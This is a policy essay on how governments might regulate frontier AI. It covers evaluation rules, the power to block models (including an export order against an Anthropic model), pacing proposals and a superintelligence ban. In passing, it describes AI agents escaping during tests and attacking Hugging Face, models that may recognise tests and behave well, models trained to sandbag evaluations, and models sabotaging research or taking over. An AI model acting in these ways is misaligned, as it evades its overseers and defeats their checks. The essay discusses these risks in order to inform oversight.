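The biggest difference is in elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do by giving it tools, better instructions or extra training. Elicitation can greatly improve a model's results, but the technique that works best on one model may not work on another. If a regulator prescribed a single technique, a dangerous model that responded badly to it might look harmless. Locks and access lists, by contrast, protect any model's weights in much the same way.

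A regulator could therefore set moderately detailed requirements for securing model weights now, with help from security agencies. IFP suggests that the government first agree on guidelines with experts and test them in a government facility. The trial would show which measures stop attackers and which only hinder researchers, before every company had to adopt them.

For dangerous capabilities, the law could name the dangers, require independent testers and make developers take the results into account before release, while leaving the choice of technique to developers and testers. More detailed rules may become practical, because outsiders have become more skilled since 2024 and the British and American institutes have tested some models together before release. Schuett and colleagues thought reporting duties could already be specific, because officials know what information they want and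 companies have reasons to withhold it. State legislators have been most precise about reporting.

### Prepare, test or set standards

In April 2026 Winter and Bullock proposed a different timetable, which they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. Winter and Bullock assume that AI may change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and could do so within ten years. If so, they argue, even a 5% chance that a programme will help justifies its cost.

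Most of this cost would fall on taxpayers. Governments would hire experts, collect confidential reports from developers, protect whistleblowers and eventually require audits. Winter and Bullock say a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have asked roughly five companies to send an email every few months. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, wants a small joint committee of Congress with its own expert staff and the power to summon the heads of AI companies.

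If the government prepares and waits, it may not have time to act once it knows enough. Winter and Bullock's own figure of 27 new laws in a year suggests that Congress couldn't write binding duties quickly. They want agencies to have flexible powers, but they deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them. Officials might then see a danger coming in great detail and be unable to stop it. Winter and Bullock answer that stricter laws had no realistic chance of passing. That was a reasonable judgement in April, but members of both parties proposed new AI bills after the attack on Hugging Face in July.

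Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in June that AI laws should now go beyond requiring disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew quite what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, because disclosure would provide the evidence for better laws. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders, backed by a government power to block dangerous models. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

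Amodei's main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that proved very good at finding security flaws. The public learned of this because Anthropic announced it, so we can infer little from this example about whether disclosure laws would expose a danger that a company preferred to keep quiet.

A clear danger may also lack a clear test. Aircraft inspectors know from decades of crashes how wings and engines fail, but Anthropic said in February that its own tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger level. If a compulsory test is just as inconclusive, officials will have to decide whether to block a model without knowing if it's dangerous. This is less of a problem for hacking, where testers can watch a model break into a computer, than for loss of control, where the model may recognise the test and behave well.

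ARI thinks the government should set the standard itself. In July it wrote that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of frontier AI. That is fair for the American state laws but too sweeping for Europe, where developers must assess and reduce systemic risks. In its August blueprint, ARI proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every developer's framework and revise them on a fixed cycle. Developers, CAISI and independent researchers would contribute, but the regulator would decide. Examiners would check whether a company followed its framework. They would also check whether the framework was good enough, which Illinois's auditors don't have to do.

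ARI would never let the level of protection fall from one cycle to the next, which would stop companies from weakening their own promises. The regulator could still replace a technical requirement if advances in safety research made it unnecessary, provided that the public was no less safe. But checking this would mean comparing the risk before and after, and nobody can reliably measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. A useless safeguard might therefore stay compulsory for years because nobody could prove that dropping it was harmless. The government would also have to carry out all the examinations at first, and it hasn't yet hired most of the experts it would need.

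Senator Maria Cantwell proposed something similar on October 7. Under her framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and auditors would check that developers met federal safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell chaired the Senate Commerce Committee from 2021 to 2025 and was its senior Democrat at the time of the proposal, so the idea has an influential supporter.

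### How much evidence is enough?

These timetables differ partly because people disagree about how much proof a government needs before it acts. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that scientific understanding should shape AI policy and that policy should produce more evidence, for instance by making companies disclose more and by protecting outside researchers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper et al., 2025) warns that too high a standard of proof would lead governments to neglect some risks. It cites tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for more evidence helped to delay regulation and protect the industries.

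Both groups want governments to gather more evidence, so they disagree less than a reader might expect from the titles. The hard cases are risks for which there may be no good evidence until the harm occurs. A regulator can study faulty hiring software by counting the applicants it has rejected, but it can't wait for a series of engineered pandemics to collect data on them. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, so a government that demands proof before imposing any duty may never get that proof.

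A duty can reasonably rest on less evidence when it imposes little burden and is easy to reverse. A duty to report incidents meets that test even if the risk turns out to be small, and IFP uses a similar criterion to choose its recommendations. Banning a useful model needs a stronger justification, but it shouldn't require certainty if the possible harm is irreversible.

### Rules that expire, update or wait

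Legislators can also plan for their own ignorance by making a law easier to change, for example by giving it an expiry date. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have ended its main duties on developers after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft's ban on state laws about model development would also have lasted three years, and its funding for CAISI would have run from 2027 to 2029.

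An expiry date pushes legislators to revisit a rule they made when they knew less. But if they don't renew it, the rule lapses however well it works, and Congress often fails to act. If the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubled every seven months, it would be about 35 times greater by the end of the three years, so the duties might lapse just when they mattered most. States could then pass their own laws only if the ban on state laws had lapsed too. If Congress renewed the ban but not the duties, developers could face no federal or state rules on how they build models.

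The law proposed in ARI's blueprint would last nine years, with each part reviewed before then. This would give a regulator more time to learn its job, but the law would still expire unless Congress renewed it. It would be safer to let the detailed requirements expire but keep a general duty of care, which would still bind developers if Congress failed to act.

Another way is to let an agency write and update the details. Winter and Bullock illustrate the need for this with SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. An agency could have changed the $100 million threshold faster than the legislature could pass another bill. An earlier version of SB 1047 allowed easier updates, but legislators added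 the fixed sum, probably to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them.

Delegation has other drawbacks. It takes decisions away from elected legislators, and the Supreme Court has recently limited how much power Congress can hand to agencies. It can be slow, as the EU's wait for technical standards showed. It changes companies' duties only if the standards are binding, and CAISI's would have been voluntary under the June draft.

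A law can also include duties that start only when certain evidence appears. IFP suggests this for automated AI research, with thresholds chosen in advance after careful analysis. People who disagree about the future might accept the same law, because anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary should expect the duty never to apply. Anthropic's old pledge to pause worked this way, but the company rewrote its policy as its models approached one of the thresholds. A law would need to prevent developers from moving the thresholds and have someone else decide when a model has crossed one. ARI's proposal would supply some of the evidence by requiring developers to report on how far they have automated their research, both every quarter and within four business days of any major change.

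The threshold also has to be low enough to leave time for a response. If a measured capability doubles every d months and the government needs L months to act, the duty should start at

danger level ÷ 2^(L/d).

Suppose that models become dangerous once they can complete tasks that take a person 400 hours, and that an agency needs a year to write a rule and hire inspectors. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, the government would have to start when models reach about 120 hours. If it doubles every four months, the government would have to start at 50. METR's current tests are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so nobody could yet tell when a model had reached either level. A low threshold also means more false alarms, because the government would act long before it knew whether the danger was real. But if the agency had already drafted the rule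 and hired the inspectors, it might need only two months. It could then wait until models reached about 280 hours, even at the faster rate.

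## Should government be able to block a model?

Officials who find a model dangerous can do little about it without the power to stop it. Under an approval regime, a developer must convince an authority that a model is safe enough before training or releasing it. A narrower power lets developers release models without approval but allows the government to stop one it finds dangerous. Congress has created neither power for AI, but in June 2026 the Trump administration used an export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

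### The cost of each mistake

An authority that reviews models can err by allowing a dangerous one or blocking a safe one. Suppose 2% of new models are dangerous, and each does $20 billion of damage if released. Suppose also that blocking a safe model costs its users and developer $1 billion. The table shows the expected cost per model under four invented arrangements.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models allowed | Safe models blocked | Waiting | Total |
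|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | $400 million | $0 | $0 | $400 million |
| Test stops 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones | $80 million | $98 million | $0 | $178 million |
| Test stops 80% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones | $80 million | $392 million | $0 | $472 million |
| As in the second row, but each model waits for its review | $80 million | $98 million | $250 million | $428 million |

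The more accurate test cuts the cost by more than half. But if it blocks too many safe models, or the queue is too long, the public would be better off without an approval regime. Greater potential harm can reverse this result. If a dangerous model did $200 billion of damage, releasing everything would cost $4 billion per model, and even the inaccurate test in the third row would cut that to about $1.2 billion. The case for requiring approval is therefore much stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary product faults.

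Officials may not give equal weight to the mistakes of approving a harmful model and blocking a safe one. An official who approves a product that kills people can expect a hearing in Congress, while the people whom a blocked product would have helped seldom find out. This tends to make regulators too cautious. With AI, officials could instead face more pressure to approve, because blocking a model disappoints its users and a wealthy developer, while a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to argue for blocking it.

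### An approved aircraft that crashed twice

Dario Amodei bases his proposal for AI on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it and can ground the aircraft later. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do many of the checks. US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person, though pilot training and air traffic control also contributed to this record.

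The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. Boeing installed software that could automatically push the plane's nose down. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided what airline pilots needed to learn about the software.

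In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and many other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

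Delegation explains only part of this failure, because the FAA had its own warning after the first crash and the power to act on it. In his essay for Anthropic, Amodei proposes that a government agency or authorised private organisations test AI models, which avoids the conflict of interest that arises when employees check their own company's work. But an AI developer, like Boeing, can change its product after the evaluator has looked at it. A law would have to require developers to report such changes and have the model retested when the changes are important.

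### What drug approval gained and cost

Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of its safety was too weak and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. Doctors abroad then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the United States escaped most of the harm. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that drugs worked.

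Requiring approval gives companies a powerful reason to run good trials, because they can't sell the drug without them, but it also makes patients wait. Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process. He wants regulators to move faster on drugs that AI helps to discover, although he also offers drug regulation as one template for regulating AI. An AI model that waited seven years for approval would be obsolete by the time it was released.

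The best evidence on delay comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to target dates. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline than among those approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data. Together, the studies suggest that hiring more reviewers is a better way to cut delay than pressing existing reviewers to meet deadlines.

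In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on the FDA, and Carson Ezell consider whether FDA-style approval would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as requiring a minimum of experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They find that it fits AI badly in several respects. The regulated product is hard to define because a developer can keep retraining a model or connect it to new tools, whereas a pill's chemistry stays the same. Nobody can list all the harms to test for, let alone estimate their probabilities. Harm can also spread beyond the people who chose to use the product, and responsibility is divided among developers, cloud companies and customers.

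Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work, but they think governments could first learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests. Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during tests, whereas a drug trial normally endangers only its volunteers.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official later said the order bars any compulsory federal licence for releasing a model. A week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected security organisations.

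At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor, known weaknesses in software. It later tested several older models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration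 of an attack. If that is right, the government blocked a model that added no danger of this kind, but the evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which wanted the model back on the market.

The legal basis was weak. Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security, the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

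Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet covered foreigners from everywhere. It is also doubtful whether a company exports a model by answering questions over the internet, because the user never receives the model's weights. The department could reply that a foreign rival might copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. But officials had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

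A legal technology company sued on June 23. On June 26, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations, and on June 30, after 18 days of restrictions, it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

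Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On June 26 OpenAI released it to about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported from a memo by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the government was approving these partners "customer by customer". Government experts tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9.

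Officially, the government had only made a request. The White House denied having given OpenAI approval, because OpenAI didn't need it. But Commerce had just shut down a competitor's best models, so OpenAI had good reason to agree. The review may also have been useful. Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

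### Who could stop a model, and why

Congress could replace this improvised system with one of several designs. The table compares five, two of which come from Anthropic.

| Design | Who could stop a model | Grounds | Limit on the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | Government, after outside tests | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Protection against favouritism, not worked out |
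| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of catastrophe | Other agencies may not suspend a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding, expiry dates |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Catastrophic harm | Must consult other officials |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | None | CAISI can only evaluate and recommend |

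Amodei's design comes closest to aircraft certification, because every model above a compute threshold would need an outside test and the government could block or reverse its release. Anthropic's later draft bill is much narrower. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable risk that it would soon do over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth danger in Amodei's essay, is not on that list. A judge would need to know how likely the damage must be, since a 1% chance of losing $10 billion and a 90% chance of losing $2 billion are both risks of losing more than $1 billion.

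According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release. It would therefore cover unreleased models like the one that helped attack Hugging Face. Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. PolicyRisk reports that such an order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final order would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. A company that broke an emergency order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

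Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on the same day in July. It would make developers keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Accounts differ on when the government could order a shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says the power would apply when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm", while an article published by Lieu's office refers to systems that "could cause" it. If officials had to wait for the harm, they could limit a disaster but not prevent it. A switch also wouldn't work on copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

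OpenAI wants compulsory evaluation without a veto, partly because it thinks no single institution should be the gatekeeper. Its rule that a developer may go ahead if CAISI misses the deadline protects developers from a slow or obstructive agency, but it has the same weakness as the 1938 drug law, which at least let Kelsey restart the review period. A government that wanted to weaken CAISI's reviews could underfund it, and developers could strain it by submitting several models at once. It would be safer to let CAISI extend the deadline once, for a published reason, and to require a basic set of tests before any release.

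Even if a law followed OpenAI's design and created no power to block models, the government could still use other powers, such as export controls, against a model that CAISI considered dangerous.

### Favours to friends and to large firms

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favor the firms it oversees, can happen without bribes. Officials who evaluate AI need help from the companies that develop it. During the GPT-5.6 review, OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to assign staff to work with government evaluators and to supply computing power for government research. This help improves the tests, but it makes the evaluators depend on the companies they judge. Congress could reduce that dependence by giving CAISI its own computers and enough money to hire people who don't expect to leave soon for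 a job with a developer.

Large firms may also gain from strict approval rules because they can more easily afford them. A $20 million review would cost 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue and 4% for one with $500 million. When Amodei published his proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Thresholds spare small companies the cost, but a growing company would start paying it just as it began to compete with the leaders.

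A regulator can favour established firms even if nobody has captured it. Carpenter showed this with a mathematical model in *Protection without Capture* (2004). An official who wants to avoid mistakes learns more about companies that apply often, and so can approve their products sooner. A new AI developer might wait longer than OpenAI for the same reason. Using the same tests and deadlines for everyone and basing fees on revenue would help.

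Political favouritism has been a greater worry since June. When the export order came, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its exclusion from defence work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later fits the explanation that it was worried about hacking. But OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic had to shut down a product already on sale.

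Nobody outside the government can tell from these facts whether it treated the two companies fairly. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the country had an informal licensing system "with no consistent rules" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Favouritism is hard to prove when there is no standard to compare a decision with.

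### Rules for the officials

The main classical liberal argument for specific rules is that they protect people from arbitrary power. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government should act by rules it has announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how it will use its power. A developer that knows the grounds for blocking a model can plan accordingly. If officials block its model anyway, it can show a court that they broke the rule, or that they let a competitor release a model with the same fault.

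A company might therefore want detailed rules to bind the government even if it doesn't want them for itself. The law can be specific about who may stop a model, what they have to prove and how soon a judge must hear the case, because governments have long experience of writing such procedures. The usual objection to detail in AI law, that nobody knows which safety methods will work, doesn't apply here. ARI, which supports much stronger regulation than most developers do, also asks for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for blocking a model.

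The events of June are a useful test of the proposed safeguards. A duty to give written reasons would have helped, since Commerce's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order would have required Commerce to find that Fable posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic could have responded with its tests of older models. The bill's expiry dates would have helped less, because the actual restrictions lasted 18 days, well within the roughly 45 days allowed for a provisional order. A renewable 90-day order could also outlast the period in which a model is worth selling.

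Anthropic's court route would have protected the company best, because Commerce would have needed to persuade a judge before stopping the model. But it would work badly in a fast emergency. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and a judge might not have ruled before it ended. American courts can already issue temporary orders in urgent cases, normally for up to 14 days, before hearing from the other side. Congress could let Commerce stop a model by itself for a similar period, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. Court review would reduce the danger of abuse but not remove it, because judges would need neutral technical experts and often defer to the government on national security.

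The law would also have to close off other ways of blocking a model. Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending a model, which makes sense only if the remaining power is strong enough for a real emergency. None of the bills would do much about a private request like the one OpenAI received. Congress could require officials to publish any request to delay or limit a release, with their reasons, within a few weeks, but let them keep details of the security flaw secret for longer.

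These safeguards protect a developer whose model the government blocks, but they don't protect the public if the government leaves a dangerous model on sale because its maker has friends in office. Since a 1985 Supreme Court decision about the FDA, American courts have generally refused to review an agency's choice not to enforce a law. Congress could require an outside evaluator to send its warning to Congress as well as to the Commerce Department, and require the department to explain in writing any decision not to act on it.

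## Would a mandated slowdown or a ban reduce the danger?

A power to block dangerous models deals with one model at a time. If the whole industry is moving too fast for anyone to judge its models properly, the law could instead slow every developer, which supporters call pacing, or ban the most capable systems. No country has yet forced frontier developers to slow down, so claims about what would happen rest mostly on forecasts and judgement.

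### What the extra time is for

In a July 2026 petition, employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They were asking for the means to slow down, so someone could sign without believing that a slowdown should begin immediately.

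Dario Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, because models were helping to build their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is conjecture, although the attack itself is documented. The speed-up is also disputed, since Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August.

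Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He says researchers can learn plenty from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. No one has tested this claim. OpenAI found and fixed flaws in its restricted systems during its own short pauses in 2026, but those were computer security flaws, which engineers understand much better than a model's goals.

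Governments could also use the time to pass laws and hire their first inspectors.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks a month gained by slowing down is worth more late in AI development than early, because more capable models are more dangerous to rush and can do more of the safety research. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, though all would begin a moderate trial.

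### Four ways to slow a developer down

In August 2026 the group published four options, which it called tentative after less than a week's work.

The simplest option, which the group treats as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that only a company's own staff use. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers. An inspector would check that every machine was either serving customers or idle. Companies could still stockpile training data for use after the pause and find cheaper ways to run their models.

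Under the next option, a company would spend at least 70% of its computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes. The company would keep earning money but have only 5% left for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as employees would check where the computing power went. A company might cheat by having a friendly customer use its model to produce training data and then sell the data back. The group would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations.

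Because the company has to publish the code and results of its safety research, an inspector doesn't have to distinguish that work from capability research. If the company used the 25% share to improve its products, its competitors would benefit from published work that it alone had funded. But the company might keep its best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to its real models. The group suggests starting at about 5% and raising the share once the publication rules work.

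Fixed percentages also restrain companies less as they buy more chips. The group assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, so about 10% would in effect still go towards better models. Suppose a developer previously used 50% for this, and its total computing power triples every year. After about 18 months, 10% of the larger total would equal the original 50%. The group proposes that the government measure capabilities and adjust the percentages. Companies could train their models to do badly on the tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks.

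A different approach is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a fifth as long as the newest one can. The rule would also delay the point at which a very capable model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. Sceptics should object to it less than to other limits, because it would hinder companies little if AI contributes little to AI research. According to the group's computer model, this rule would allow faster progress at first than the 70% and 25% shares would, and slower progress once models are more capable, which is better if the late stages are the most dangerous.

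An inspector would have to read records of what each model did and decide which tasks counted as AI research. That decision is easy if a model designs a training run, but harder if it repairs a database that researchers happen to use. It is also hard to say when training ends, as a reader commented under the AI Futures Project's post. A company could declare a model finished, keep improving it with small updates and claim nine months later that it was old. The same reader worried that capabilities would build up in unused models while researchers learned little about how those models behave in practice.

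Amodei proposed a shorter wait in November. Under the proposal, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next ones for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the period. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports. On the same four-month trend, a 90-day-old model can handle tasks about 60% as long as those the newest model can handle, and a 14-day-old model can handle tasks about 92% as long. The trial may therefore show whether a waiting period is practical, but it will hardly slow development.

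The last option is a limit on assessed risk. Independent assessors would work inside each company and estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay below a limit. A company could stay below the limit by slowing down, withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving, or using a safer, less efficient design. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if done well, because the aim is to reduce risk, and speed is only a rough proxy for risk.

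It is also the easiest to do badly. Assessors would examine a company's safety case and emergency plans, then turn them into a number that nobody can check against experience. Companies would press the assessors for a low number. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. METR has already produced a risk report with companies' cooperation, but it contains no numerical estimates.

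### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project illustrates how a limit on takeover risk could be set, using numbers it says are highly uncertain. It supposes that three companies need 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. It also supposes that a full-speed race would carry a 75% chance of takeover, and that regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group converts the 40% into a limit of roughly 1% per company per month.

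The conversion is correct if the companies' risks are independent. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. At a 1% risk per company-month, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. Different assumptions would change this figure considerably.

| Monthly risk per company | Length | How the companies' risks are related | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 months | Independent | 42% |
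| 1% | 18 months | All fail together or none does | 17% |
| 1% | 30 months | Independent | 60% |
| 2.5% | 18 months | Independent | 75% |

The third row is a problem for the proposal. The 18-month figure is for a race at full speed, but the limit is meant to slow development. If regulation stretched development to 30 months and every company stayed just under 1%, the total risk would be 60% instead of 40%. To keep it at 40%, the monthly limit would have to be about 0.57%. A regulator should therefore set a limit for the whole period, or for each step up in capability, because a monthly limit lets the total risk grow with every month of delay.

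Even 1% is very high. The group notes that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. It still thinks companies might struggle to meet the 1% limit, because they would have to prepare for surprises such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected.

### Which rules could a government abuse?

A risk limit gives officials and assessors wide discretion. If they dislike a company, they can rate its models as too dangerous, and the company will struggle to prove bias. The AI Futures Project argues that a uniform rule on computing power is harder to abuse because every frontier company has to meet the same percentage. A company could bribe officials to ignore a breach, but the breach would be easier to prove. In June 2026, officials restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 without explaining the security concern in detail,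 which supports the group's point.

The same percentage can still affect companies very differently. A developer with a popular chatbot can easily use 70% of its computing power to serve customers, while a research start-up with nothing to sell can't. A government could use such a rule to hurt the start-up deliberately without naming it. Officials would also decide which code a company could keep secret. These choices would at least be few and visible, and a court could compare how officials treated each company.

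### A ban on something nobody has defined well

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think pacing is too weak. On September 23, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

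The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in two different ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their September 23 release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both descriptions also include systems that could disempower humanity.

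The summary's wording could ban products already on sale. GPT-6 Astra and its competitors match an ordinary adult at a broad range of tasks, including writing software, translating, summarising contracts and solving advanced mathematics problems. The release's wording is narrower, but it doesn't specify which humans to compare the model with. Suppose a regulator lists 20 domains, and a model beats the average adult in 14 of them and the best specialist in three. The model would count as superintelligent if the standard were the average adult, but would fall far short if it were the best specialist. The regulator could also change the result by counting algebra and geometry as one domain or two. METR's tests also can't yet reliably measure how well models handle long projects.

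The part about disempowering humanity describes the danger better but is harder to test. No existing model is known to be able to overthrow a government, and proving that ability by experiment would itself be a disaster. Officials would have to infer it from skills such as hacking and deception. They would also have to decide whether to judge one copy of a model or the hundreds of copies that might work together, as copies did against Hugging Face.

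Because capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training, a developer might cross the legal threshold without knowing it. Long prison terms would make careful companies stay well below the threshold, which the sponsors may want, but people should know what conduct could send them to prison. Most of the bill's practical effect would therefore come from the pause and the approval system. Casar also says the bill would halt AI that builds new AI in place of humans, and AI that can develop biological or chemical weapons. Regulators could test for these abilities more directly than for superintelligence. Keep the Future Human instead proposes global limits on computing power, which is easier to measure, although any fixed limit becomes less useful as training gets more efficient.

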